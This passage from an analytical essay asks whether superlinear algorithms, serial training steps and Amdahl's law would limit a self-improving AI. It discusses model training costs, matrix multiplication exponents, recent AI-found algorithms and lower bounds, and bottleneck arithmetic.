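Developers no longer follow the rule closely. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the rule gives the lowest error only for a fixed training budget, and that developers now train smaller models on far more text because small models are cheaper to run. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, which is about 670 for each of the 49 billion parameters that a token uses. It trained the smaller V4-Flash, which uses 13 billion parameters per token, on 32 trillion. V4-Pro uses 3.8 times as many parameters per token as V4-Flash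 and took 3.9 times as much compute to train. Training compute will grow roughly linearly with model size for a developer who has already used most of the good text available, because only the model can still grow.

### Steps that must run in sequence

The costs discussed so far are counts of operations, which a developer can handle by buying more chips. But some parts of training take time no matter how many chips there are. Training steps must run in sequence, because each step uses a batch of text to adjust the parameters, and the next step starts from the adjusted parameters. More chips allow larger batches and therefore fewer steps, but only up to a point called the critical batch size. Beyond it, extra text in a batch adds little information about how to adjust the parameters, so the run needs more text overall to reach the same quality.

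The critical batch size grows with the amount of training text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a fitted rule in which it grows as the number of tokens to the power 0.47. At that batch size, the number of training steps grows as the number of tokens to the power 0.53, so doubling the text adds about 44% more steps. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) finds that, at a given batch size, model size hardly affects the number of steps needed to reach a given error. The sequential part of training therefore grows more slowly than the total work.

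Data movement can still limit the size of a training run. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, modelled three-month runs on the hardware of the time. In their model, chips spend a growing share of their time moving data above about 10^28 operations. Above about 10^31, the run is impossible because the delays of its sequential steps add up to more than three months. For comparison, the formula gives about 10^25 operations for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They estimate that better connections between chips might raise the limits a hundredfold. Going further would require larger batches or models with fewer, wider layers.

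A shortage of text could make the problem much worse. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on repeated passes through the same text and found that unusually small batches worked best. Extrapolating to a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of unique text, Min estimated that getting close to the lowest possible error would take 214 passes, or about 340 million steps. At 2.1 seconds per step, that is 22.6 years on 6,144 Nvidia H100 chips. Splitting the model over eight times as many chips would make training 3.75 times faster, reducing the time to six years, but splitting it further gave no additional speed in Min's simulation.

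Min calls the example illustrative, and the extrapolation is very long. It also describes the best possible result, but a developer with a deadline can accept a slightly worse one. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, batches eight times as large raised the error measure from 2.946 to 3.030. The number of steps can also be reduced. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) found that the critical batch size starts near zero and rises during training. Increasing the batch size to match let a one-billion-parameter model reach slightly better quality in 43% fewer steps.

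### Communication between chips

Chips that share a training run have to exchange results at every step. In the simplest arrangement, each chip has a copy of the model and processes part of the batch, and then all the chips combine the changes they have calculated. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that each chip must receive about two numbers per parameter, almost regardless of how many chips take part. If a developer divides the same batch among twice as many chips, each one has half the arithmetic to do but the same amount of data to receive, so with enough chips the exchange takes longer than the arithmetic.

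*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports that communication became the main bottleneck in training the Apertus models on the Swiss supercomputer Alps once the system was stable. After much tuning, a 70-billion-parameter model ran on 4,096 chips at about 80% efficiency relative to the smallest test, on 32 chips, so 128 times the hardware gave roughly 100 times the speed. Other clusters scale worse. *When Scaling Fails* (Gopalan and Ali, 2026) reports diminishing returns well before the theoretical limits in several large clusters, and identical models and software scaled very differently depending on the network.

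These losses resemble a superlinear algorithm in that doubling the hardware yields less than double the output. But they depend on engineering that varies between clusters, so no fixed exponent describes them.

### Writing one token at a time

A model can read a long text quickly because each layer handles all the tokens at once. The 64-layer model in the earlier example reads 32,768 tokens in 64 sequential stages. Writing the same number of tokens takes about 2.1 million stages, because each new token must pass through all 64 layers before the model can start the next one. The number of stages grows only linearly with the answer's length, but extra chips do little to reduce it.

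Loading data from memory also slows writing. For each new token, as the chip company MatX explains, the hardware has to load all the parameters and the stored data for every earlier token. A developer can serve many users together so that the hardware loads the parameters once for all of them, but each user's text needs its own stored data. With full attention and one byte per number, the example model stores about a megabyte per token. At a million tokens, it would have to load a terabyte to write each further token, about 15 times the size of the model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's design cuts this stored data to 10% of its predecessor's.

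*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul et al., 2025) argues that many important problems require sequential work. Complexity theorists widely believe that some problems with polynomial-time algorithms have no fast parallel ones. Simulating colliding particles appears to be such a problem in general, because each collision depends on earlier ones. A transformer can't solve the general case of such a problem in a single pass, but it can if it writes out intermediate steps. Liu and colleagues concede that this concerns the hardest cases and that an approximate answer found in parallel is often good enough. Where the hypothesis applies, a developer with a million chips can run many more AIs but can't make one AI's chain of reasoning a million times faster. This affects how long each round of self-improvement takes, which isn't directly connected to the exponents in the algorithms' costs.

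### Whether anything is cubic

The exponents in a current system depend on which quantity the developer increases.

| What doubles | What it costs | Factor | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | Operations to read a text of fixed length | 2 | 1 |
| Text length, where full attention dominates | Operations to read the text | 4 | 2 |
| Text length, with only fixed-size tables | Operations to read the text | 2 | 1 |
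| Parameters and training tokens together | Training operations | 4 | 2 |
| Training tokens, at the critical batch size | Sequential training steps | 1.44 | 0.53 |
| Length of the answer | Sequential stages to write it | 2 | 1 |

At least one routine in use is cubic. DeepSeek trains its V4 models with Muon, an optimiser, which is the rule that turns the results of a batch into changes to the parameters. Before applying the changes to a matrix, Muon repeatedly multiplies the table of changes by itself. For a square matrix of width d, this takes on the order of d^3 operations, however much text the batch contains. With ten rounds of three multiplications, a width of 8,192 and batches of eight million tokens, this adds about 1% to the training compute. That share hardly rises as models grow. If a developer doubles the training text and also doubles the parameters by making the model wider, the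 width rises by 41% and the critical batch size by 39%, so the rest of the work in each step grows almost as fast as Muon's.

Cubic growth can also occur when several quantities grow together. If a developer doubles the number of layers, the amount of training text and the length of each text, the compute that full attention uses in training rises eightfold. All three quantities affect what a model can do, so this is the closest that present systems come to the N^3 of the original argument. However, full attention accounts for most of the training compute only if the training texts are very long, and developers usually do most of the training on much shorter ones. With fixed-size tables in place of full attention, the increase would be fourfold.

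Choosing a different unit of size can produce a larger exponent. Doubling a model's width quadruples its parameters, and if the training text grows in proportion to the parameters, training compute rises 16-fold. Compute then grows as the fourth power of width but as the square of the parameter count. If the text stays fixed, compute grows linearly with the parameter count. Width is not a measure of intelligence, so the fourth power doesn't make AI an N^4 problem. Premise 1 is true of full attention, but there is no particular reason to use N^3 for these systems.

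## Ways around a superlinear algorithm

Premise 2 is that a self-improving AI can neither avoid its superlinear algorithm nor replace it with one that needs less computation. Developers have already done both with attention. A model that stores its past in fixed-size tables avoids computing full attention, and an indexer gets most of the benefit of full attention with much less computation. In general, an AI or its developers can swap a hard problem for an easier one, or keep the problem and look for a faster algorithm. Mathematicians can sometimes prove a limit on how fast an algorithm for the original problem can be.

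### Asking for something easier

Gwern lists ways to avoid hard problems in reply to the eight-step argument mentioned earlier, which is broader than Naam's. The first step is that most tasks an intelligent agent faces are in difficult classes such as the NP-hard problems. These are at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them. The next steps are that anyone can solve such tasks only when they are small, so the best agent solves only slightly larger ones than its rivals. The remaining steps conclude that the long-term consequences are small. Gwern grants that the conclusion follows from the premises but considers each of the first five premises doubtful or false.

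The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, and it was the most pessimistic example in the discussion of growth rates, where doubling the hardware raised the number of cities from 1,000 to 1,001. Real solvers do far better than this. Gwern reports that they have found the shortest tour through 85,900 cities, and that by 2007 they had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474% of the optimum. On a 10,000-kilometre route, that error would be less than five kilometres.

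Solvers manage this partly because the exponential growth applies to the worst arrangement of cities, and real maps have structure that a program can exploit. They also avoid much of the computation by stopping early, since the last fraction of a percent of improvement can take a very large share of it.

Logic problems show the same gap between the worst case and the usual one. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether n yes-or-no variables can be set so that every clause in a formula is true, where each clause contains three variables. Trying every assignment takes 2^n steps. Gwern quotes a 2012 paper by Jussi Rintanen, whose planning program turned a benchmark problem about satellites into a logic formula with 19.9 million variables and 70 million clauses, and solved it in 14.5 seconds.

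Heuristics don't always work. Cryptographers choose problems for which nobody has found a good shortcut even on typical inputs, and a SAT solver can't recover the key of a well-designed cipher, even though the formula describing the cipher is far smaller than the one about satellites. So complexity theory is of some use in predicting what is hard in practice. But AI research looks more like route planning than code-breaking, because nobody designs model training to be as hard as possible, and a developer would accept a model 0.05% worse than the best one.

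Gwern also suggests using randomness and tolerating a tiny risk of error. Suppose someone wants to check a program's answer after it has multiplied two 1,000-by-1,000 tables. Repeating the schoolbook calculation takes a billion multiplications. In the 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds found a faster check, which multiplies the original tables and the answer by a random list of zeros and ones and compares the results. This takes about three million multiplications, and a wrong answer passes at most half the time. If the check is repeated 40 times with new lists, a wrong answer has less than one chance in a trillion of passing every time. For tables with N rows, the number of multiplications grows as N^2 for this check and as N^3 for repeating the calculation.

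An algorithm may also be more general than the job requires. Any method that sorts by comparing items provably needs at least 18.5 million comparisons to sort a million items in the worst case. But if the items are whole numbers from 0 to 100, a program can count how often each number occurs and write them out in order. That minimum doesn't apply to this program because it doesn't compare items, and its running time is linear.

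Better code and specialised chips can make an algorithm much faster without changing its exponent. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes and tests programs, cut the training time of a Gemini model by about 1% in this way.

People can also rearrange the world so that the hard problem doesn't come up. A warehouse robot needs much less visual skill if its owner puts barcodes on the floor. In AI research, developers who can't afford to test every idea on a full-sized model test ideas on small ones and extrapolate from the results.

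The technologist Nathan Myhrvold, whom Gwern quotes, argued that provably hard problems would keep mathematicians employed, and named chess and Go as AI's most impressive successes so far. Gwern points out that those games are computationally hard in the same sense. Perfect play on large boards remains out of reach, but a program only has to play better than its opponent to win.

### Computational chemistry

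Naam's own example shows the tradeoff in replacing an exact method with an approximate one. Chemists use approximations because the time needed to solve the equations of quantum mechanics exactly grows exponentially with the number of electrons. In the table, N is the size of the simulated system.

| Method | Time grows roughly as | Cost of a system ten times as large | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
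| Coupled cluster, in its standard accurate form | N^7 | 10 million times | Reliability for some difficult cases, such as breaking bonds |
| Density functional theory | N^3 | 1,000 times | An exact account of how electrons affect one another |
| Machine-learned force field | N | 10 times | Reliability for arrangements of atoms unlike those in its training data |

Coupled cluster tracks how electrons avoid each other in groups of up to three, and chemists often judge faster methods by its results. Density functional theory works with the overall density of electrons and an approximate formula for the rest. A machine-learned force field is trained on the output of one of these methods. It typically calculates each atom's energy from nearby atoms only, so its running time is linear, but many versions handle long-range electrical forces badly for the same reason.

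Naam described the fastest methods of 2014 as the most limited and least accurate. Learned force fields have since weakened that trade-off. They can be nearly as accurate as the method that produced their training data when the atoms and their arrangements resemble those in that data. Researchers still have to run that slower method to create the training examples, but the examples can be small systems, and the trained model can then simulate much larger ones.

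Chemists have also lowered the exponent of coupled cluster itself. Electrons far apart hardly affect one another, so "local" versions of the method skip most of the distant pairs. For large molecules, the running time of these versions grows almost linearly instead of as N^7, and they typically recover about 99.9% of the energy that comes from electrons avoiding each other.

Protein folding is a more extreme case. Naam's follow-up post lists some forms of it among the exponentially difficult problems. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which won the field's main prediction contest by a wide margin in 2020, learned from more than 100,000 known structures to predict a protein's finished shape without simulating folding. It works from the protein's sequence and the sequences of its evolutionary relatives. Its predictions are often about as accurate as experiments, but they don't show how the protein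 gets into that shape. They are also less reliable for proteins with few known relatives, proteins with no fixed shape, and the effects of single mutations.

AlphaFold 2 gets around an exponential algorithm by using a cubic one. Some of its layers take time that grows as the cube of the protein's length, but most proteins have only a few hundred amino acids, so this is rarely a serious obstacle.

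The accuracy these methods lose matters for some purposes. At room temperature, an error of 1.4 kilocalories per mole in a reaction's energy barrier changes the predicted rate tenfold, and density functional theory's errors are often larger. Someone designing a catalyst may therefore still need coupled cluster. AI training tolerates rougher calculations, and some developers already do much of the arithmetic with numbers rounded to eight bits.

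### Faster matrix multiplication

The other way to get around a superlinear algorithm is to solve the same problem in fewer steps. Matrix multiplication is the best-studied case, and researchers have tried for decades to lower its exponent from the schoolbook method's 3.

Volker Strassen made the first improvement in 1969. If each table is cut into four blocks, the schoolbook method needs eight products of blocks. Strassen found a way to use seven, with some extra additions. Each product of blocks is itself a multiplication of smaller tables, so the same trick applies at every level. For tables with 1,024 rows, ten rounds of halving reduce the number of multiplications from 8^10, about 1.07 billion, to 7^10, about 280 million. The exponent falls to the base-2 logarithm of 7, or about 2.81.

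By 1990, Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd had lowered the upper bound on the exponent for matrix multiplication to 2.376, and then progress nearly stopped. Alman and Vassilevska Williams, for example, lowered the bound from 2.37287 to 2.37286. By 2026 it stood at 2.371177. OpenAI's models then proved a bound of 2.258 in September and 9/4 (2.25) in early October. On 24 November they proved that no lower exponent is possible. Maier (2026) notes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that many researchers had expected 2, the exponent for simply writing down the N^2 entries of the result.

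| Method | Exponent | Cost of doubling N | Largest N after compute doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook | 3 | 8 times | 1.26 times as large |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 7 times | 1.28 times |
| Best bound before autumn 2026 | 2.371 | 5.2 times | 1.34 times |
| Best possible | 2.25 | 4.8 times | 1.36 times |

The last column shows only a modest benefit for a self-improving AI. Replacing the schoolbook method with the best possible one would raise the gain from each doubling of compute from 26% to 36%. The column leaves out the one-off gain from a better exponent, which grows with the size of the tables.

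The percentages depend on measuring size by the number of rows. A table with N rows has N^2 entries, so measured by entries, the problem that opened the argument is not far from linear. The schoolbook exponent is 1.5 and the best possible one is 1.125. Doubling the compute then allows 59% more entries with the schoolbook method and 85% more with the best possible one.

No method with an exponent near 2.37 or below is useful at practical sizes. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, calls the new method "galactic", a term for algorithms whose constant factors are so large that they would be faster only on inputs far bigger than anyone will ever have. OpenAI's October proof showed that fast algorithms exist without constructing one, and Pass then worked out an explicit one.

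Pass's algorithm extends Strassen's idea. Strassen cuts a table into a 2-by-2 arrangement of blocks, whereas Pass cuts it into a v-by-v arrangement and saves a larger share of the products. The catch is the size of v, since the method saves nothing on a table with fewer than v rows. The construction depends on a whole number c, and the exponent it can approach is

exponent = 1.5 × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

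The exponent approaches 2.367 for c = 10, already below the old record, and 2.261 for c = 100, but only when the construction uses many variables. With 2d variables, a single stage uses c^(2d) polynomial products. For c = 10 and d = 5, that is ten billion, before Pass combines three versions of the stage and repeats it.

Usable methods have barely improved since Strassen's in 1969. *Exploiting the Structure in Tensor Decompositions for Matrix Multiplication* (Kauers, Moosbauer and Wood, 2026) gives a method with an exponent of 2.8016 and a reasonable constant factor, using a 6-by-6 arrangement of blocks. On tables with 8,192 rows, the lower exponent would save about 5% compared with Strassen's method if the constant factors were the same. AI software rarely uses even Strassen's method, because its extra additions and data movement cancel much of the saving, it is somewhat less accurate numerically,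 and AI chips have circuits built for the schoolbook calculation.

### How often algorithms improve

Matrix multiplication might be unusually hard to speed up. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson surveyed 113 families of algorithms, where a family is all the algorithms for one problem. About half the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved so much that people could use them in entirely new ways. For moderately large problems, between 30% and 43% of the families, depending on the problem size, had gained at least as much from better algorithms as from better hardware.

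So a self-improving AI that depends on a superlinear algorithm has a fair chance of being stuck with it, at least if algorithms keep improving as they did under human researchers. The survey probably somewhat overstates how useful past progress was, because it mostly calculates improvements from published running-time formulas and ignores changes in constant factors. It therefore counts galactic algorithms, which are faster only on inputs too large to occur in practice, as successes. But it also misses much of the progress in chemistry and route planning, because the formulas describe exact solutions in the worst case, and the big gains in those fields came from accepting approximate answers.

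The survey also ends before AI systems could do this kind of research. Between 1990 and 2026, people lowered the matrix multiplication exponent by about 0.005. OpenAI's models then lowered it by another 0.12 within weeks. Their result is a poor guide to practical progress, but it suggests that the historical rate may not predict how much AI can lower an exponent.

### AI-generated algorithms from autumn 2026

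Several other famous bounds fell in October and November 2026. *What AI math is like* (vitalik.eth.limo, 2026), an article on Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin's website, describes most of the new algorithms as galactic.

The Fourier transform converts N samples of a signal into the strengths of N frequencies. Since 1965, the standard fast method has taken on the order of N log N operations. In early October OpenAI's models found a method that takes very slightly fewer operations, which Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, called faster "in some VERY theoretical sense". A much stronger result in November replaced log N with roughly its square root. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, works out how much this could save. When N is a million, log N is roughly 20, and the square root of 20 is roughly 4.5. The new method could therefore be only four or five times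 faster at that size, even if its constant factors were no worse than the old method's. The theorem also counts only arithmetic, while real programs spend much of their time moving data, so MRI scanners and audio software will keep using the old method.

Multiplying integers with n binary digits also took on the order of n log n steps, which most experts thought was optimal. The October algorithm needs n × (log n)^(1−ε) steps, where ε is 2^−182 according to Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*. For numbers with 10^80 digits, about one for every atom in the observable universe, the formula gives a saving of roughly one part in 10^54. Harvey, who helped to find the previous record algorithm, nevertheless considers the theoretical gap enormous, because the earlier improvements were smaller than any fixed power of log n.

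The article on Buterin's site shows why the new algorithm is impractical. To multiply two long integers, a computer splits each into digits, takes the Fourier transform of both lists, multiplies matching entries and transforms back. The new algorithm arranges the entries in a grid with one dimension for each of several different primes, so that it can do one step of the transform along many dimensions at once. It can do huge batches of these combined steps with slightly less computation, but only when there are many dimensions. Even a grid built from the first 15 primes has about 6 × 10^17 cells.

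The most surprising result was the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that solving 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case for some constant c above zero. OpenAI's models refuted it by finding an algorithm that takes fewer than 2^(cn) steps for every such c once n is large enough. An internal Claude model also found such an algorithm on 16 October, after writing 14 million tokens with no human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

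In practice neither changes what a SAT solver can do. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated how large a formula must be before OpenAI's method stops searching exhaustively through all the assignments. The version in the main text needs at least 2^(10^10) variables. A better version in an appendix still searches exhaustively whenever the formula has fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which includes every formula that could fit in any computer's memory.

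The refutation matters more because it weakens arguments like premise 2. Computer scientists had used the hypothesis and a stronger variant to show that many other algorithms could not be improved much. For instance, Feyza Duman Keles and colleagues proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (2022) that computing attention takes quadratic time if the stronger variant is true. The variant is false, so their theorem no longer gives any reason to think that quadratic time is necessary. The refutation doesn't provide a faster algorithm, though, so whether anyone can compute full attention in much less than quadratic time is an open question again.

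Linear programming chooses the best plan when the goal and all the limits are weighted sums, such as the cheapest diet that supplies enough of every nutrient. The older polynomial-time methods take more arithmetic steps when the numbers in the problem have more digits. In November OpenAI's models found a polynomial-time method whose number of steps doesn't depend on the digits. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls finding such a method one of the two big open problems in optimization. A better worst-case guarantee won't necessarily help industry, because the simplex method, which companies have used since the 1940s, is already fast on real inputs, though it can take exponential time on contrived ones.

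The other problem concerned the shapes that the simplex method explores. The possible plans form a many-sided solid, and the method walks along its edges from corner to corner until no neighbouring corner is better. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, reports that no polynomial bounds the length of the shortest walk between two corners of such a solid. Any method that only walks along edges must therefore sometimes take more than polynomial time, however well it chooses its route. But linear programming has a polynomial-time algorithm that doesn't walk along the edges. This is a clear example of why premise 2 needs more than a slow algorithm to show that a problem is slow.

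A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a linear-time algorithm for finding one without randomness, and wrote that AI had generated the main ideas. Of these cases, this is the only one where a superlinear running time became exactly linear, but the practical gain is close to nothing. A randomised algorithm from the 1990s already took linear time on average, and the best earlier method without randomness exceeded linear time by a factor that stays below five for any network that could physically exist.

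The autumn results are strong evidence that AI can find asymptotically better algorithms where people had failed for decades, but only weak evidence that those algorithms will speed up AI. This is because the targets were famous theoretical questions, for which constant factors don't count. A company that wanted faster training would ask its models for practical speedups instead, as DeepMind did with AlphaEvolve.

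### Proved lower bounds

An exact algorithm has to read every part of the input that can change the answer and then write the answer down, which for most problems takes at least linear time. An approximate answer can take less. For example, an opinion poll estimates the views of a hundred million people from a sample of a thousand, and it would not need a larger sample for a country ten times the size.

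Limits above linear are much harder to prove, and several of the important ones date from November 2026. OpenAI's lower bound for matrix multiplication applies to tables of every size, not just very large ones. It shows that multiplying two tables with n rows takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For 8,192 rows, that is about 320 million, while the schoolbook method takes 550 billion, about 1,700 times as many. A large practical improvement could therefore still exist, but no algorithm can use only a fixed number of operations per entry whatever the tables' size.

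A linear circuit needs at least a constant times N times the square root of log N operations to compute the Fourier transform of N samples. Linear circuits, in which every step forms a weighted sum of two earlier values, are the standard model for the problem. The bound still holds if the output may be wrong in a small number of places, or wrong by a matrix with a simple structure. It is only slightly superlinear, since going from a million samples to two million multiplies the minimum by 2.05.

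Testing a list for duplicates also has a superlinear lower bound in the networks of simple operations that OpenAI's matrix proof uses. The number of operations per bit of input grows as some fixed power of the length of each item, though Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) notes that the exact size of this excess over linear growth is still unknown.

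Much steeper limits exist for other problems. In a blog post about the November results, *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) mentions that both OpenAI and Anthropic have proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. It follows that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent exactly for every table of numbers. The permanent is a sum of products of the table's entries, similar to the determinant but without minus signs. If no entry is negative, however, a randomised algorithm from the early 2000s can approximate the permanent to any desired accuracy in polynomial time, with a small risk of error.

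It is still unknown whether P equals NP, which would mean that a computer can solve in polynomial time every problem whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. Aaronson now thinks that a proof of P ≠ NP, the answer most experts expect, is not far off. Such a proof would establish that no polynomial-time algorithm finds the shortest tour for every set of cities, but it would not affect the length of the tour already found for 1,904,711 cities.

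### What remains of premise 2

The November proofs give premise 2 an example that is both certain and relevant to AI. Language models spend most of their computation multiplying matrices, and exact matrix multiplication cannot take linear time in the number of entries. The premise was weaker in the summer of 2026, when an exponent of 2 still seemed possible and many researchers expected it.

But the theorem is about exact products of arbitrary matrices, and a developer doesn't have to compute those. Mixture-of-experts models skip most of their parameters for each token, and rounded arithmetic already gives slightly wrong products. A developer might also train a network whose matrices have a special structure that lets them be multiplied with fewer operations. Ruling out these alternatives would require a proof that a given level of capability needs the full calculation, and no known theorem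 comes close to that.

In practice, however, a self-improving AI could easily spend years running a superlinear routine even though no theorem rules out a faster one, because nobody, including the AI, has found a replacement that is faster on real hardware. AI chips still multiply matrices by the schoolbook method more than half a century after Strassen's algorithm, and about half the algorithm families in Sherry and Thompson's survey hardly improved. Such a limit would reflect only the current state of research on that routine, and it could disappear at any time.

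## Amdahl's law and the slowest part

A superlinear routine that nobody can replace may still do little to slow a self-improving AI. Premise 3 is that the whole process goes no faster than its slowest part, but a process can get much faster before that part limits it. How much faster depends on the part's share of the total time. Amdahl's law gives the overall speed-up when only part of a process gets faster.

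### The formula

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued in *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* (1967) that extra processors bring limited gains because some of the work has to run in sequence. Other engineers at the time expected the next big advances to come from connecting many computers. According to HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015), Amdahl estimated that about 40% of the work was sequential and that extra processors could make a computer at most five to seven times as fast. A 40% share would limit the speedup to 2.5 times, but Amdahl allowed for designers reducing that share.

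To derive the law, suppose a process takes one unit of time, and a fraction f of that time goes to steps that an AI makes s times as fast. Those steps now take f/s. The other steps still take 1 − f. Dividing the old time by the new time gives:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

As s grows, f/s shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − f). With f = 0.9, the limit is 10.

| Share of the time that gets faster | Speed-up if those steps run 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instantly |
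|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |

Amdahl's law implies that the gains from a self-improvement loop shrink with each round. Suppose that in every round an AI doubles the speed of the steps that originally took 90% of the time, and cannot speed up the rest. The first round makes the whole process 82% faster, the second 69%, the third 53% and the sixth 12%. After four rounds the process is 6.4 times as fast as it was originally, and the steps that never improved take 64% of its running time.

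The formula doesn't include the running-time exponent k. A routine that takes 1% of the time limits the overall speedup to a factor of 100, whether the routine is linear or cubic. The limit comes from whatever the AI can't speed up, which may not be the step that takes longest today.

The derivation assumes a fixed list of necessary steps, each taking a fixed share of the original time. If those assumptions fail, the real limit can be much tighter than the formula gives, or there may be no limit.

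### When the problem grows

The shares change with the size of the task if the routines' running times grow at different rates. Suppose a task of size N takes 99N + N^3 steps, 99N for some linear routines and N^3 for a cubic one. At N = 1, the cubic routine takes one step in a hundred, and a programmer would sensibly ignore it. At N = 10, it takes 1,000 of 1,990 steps, and at N = 100, it takes 1,000,000 of 1,009,900.

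Other tasks change in the opposite direction. If a program always needs 10 steps to start up and then 90N steps to solve a problem of size N, the start-up becomes a negligible share of the work as N grows. For each task, the table gives the share of the work that nobody can speed up, and the overall speed-up if everything else became instant.

| N | Cubic part's share of 99N + N^3 | Largest speed-up | Start-up's share of 10 + 90N | Largest speed-up |
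|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| 10 | 50% | 2 | 1.1% | 91 |
| 100 | 99% | 1.01 | 0.11% | 901 |

The first task is close to the best case for the argument from superlinear algorithms. Raising N from 1 to 10 takes only 20 times the compute, but raising it from 10 to 100 multiplies the compute by another 507. Someone who measured only the first stretch would estimate a running-time exponent of 1.3, while the second stretch gives 2.7. An AI's early improvements could therefore go smoothly and its later ones stall, even though it runs the same routine throughout.

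In the 64-layer model described earlier, full attention's share of the computation rises from 1.5% to 94% as texts get longer, and developers have responded by replacing much of it. Other superlinear routines, such as the cubic step in the Muon optimiser, never come to dominate the computation.

The start-up example illustrates Gustafson's law, the usual reply to Amdahl. Gustafson's *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988) described three programs at Sandia National Laboratories whose sequential share was between 0.4% and 0.8%. For those shares, Amdahl's formula allows a speed-up of roughly 110 to 200 on 1,024 processors, but the measured speed-ups were 1,016 to 1,021.

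The difference comes from what people do with a bigger computer. Gustafson's point was that they hardly ever run the old problem on it, except in academic research. They run a larger problem in about the same time. Suppose a job takes one day on P processors, and a share q of that day is sequential. A single processor would need q days for the sequential part and P × (1 − q) days for the rest:

scaled speed-up = q + P × (1 − q)

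With 1,024 processors, this gives speedups of 1,020 for q = 0.4% and 1,016 for q = 0.8%. As HPCwire notes, the formula assumes that the sequential part doesn't grow with the problem, or grows slowly enough to ignore. A cubic routine that must run sequentially badly violates that assumption.

Training a language model is closer to Gustafson's case, since the number of sequential steps grows more slowly than the total work. If training a model takes three months, a developer with ten times as many chips can train a larger one in the same time. Using those chips to train the original model in nine days is much harder, because its steps still have to run in sequence. A self-improvement loop can therefore avoid Amdahl's limit if it needs each AI to be larger than the last, but not if it needs each one sooner.

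### A measured case

In May 2025, Google announced that AlphaEvolve, the program-writing system mentioned earlier, had sped up part of the training of Gemini, the family of models it is built on. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the system found a better way to divide a large matrix multiplication into smaller pieces. This made the kernel, a small program that performs the multiplication on the chip, 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

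Those two numbers imply the kernel's share of the training time. If "23% faster" means the kernel does 1.23 times as much work per second, its running time falls by 18.7%. To save 1% of the total training time, the kernel must originally have taken about 5.3% of it. If the phrase means each run takes 23% less time, the share is 4.3%. Because the 1% is rounded, the share could be anywhere from about 2% to 8%. With a share of 5%, even an infinitely fast kernel would make the training run only about 5% faster.

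An AI that can improve only that kernel is in the position premise 3 describes, but AlphaEvolve improved other things too. The same announcement lists a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide compute, a speed-up of up to 32.5% in an attention kernel, and a simpler circuit for a future chip. If every part of training became 23% faster, training as a whole would too. The system also cut kernel tuning from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments, which speeds up engineering, a different step of the loop.

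A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported larger gains at two customers. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformer models. Schrödinger, which makes software for chemists, trained and ran its machine-learned force fields roughly four times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the improved parts must have taken at least half of the original time at Klarna and at least about three-quarters at Schrödinger. Google had presumably tuned its own training code much more thoroughly, which would leave less to improve. These are selected successes, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that an AI can only ever speed up a small part of the work.

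### Thorstad's bottlenecks

Thorstad applies the same arithmetic to self-improvement. An algorithm consists of processes such as search, computation and storage, which consist of smaller processes. It can run no faster than the slowest of them. If nine-tenths of the processes can get faster and the rest can't, Thorstad says, the algorithm can become at most ten times as fast.

That example counts processes, but the law depends on time. The limit is ten only if the tenth of the processes that can't be sped up takes a tenth of the time. If it takes 1%, the limit is 100, and if it takes half, the limit is 2. The law also limits only how quickly a system can do the same work, not how good the work can become. A chess program with a better way of judging positions plays better even if every part of it runs at the old speed.

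Thorstad gives two reasons to expect some parts to be hard to improve. First, people have worked on search algorithms and neural networks for a long time, so there may be little left to gain. Second, better hardware requires mines, factories, equipment and energy, which nobody could make thousands of times more efficient overnight. The second reason is convincing for a loop that has to build new chips each time, but much less so for one that improves software on existing chips. The first is harder to judge, but a component that is already close to perfect holds the system back only if it takes a large share of the total time.

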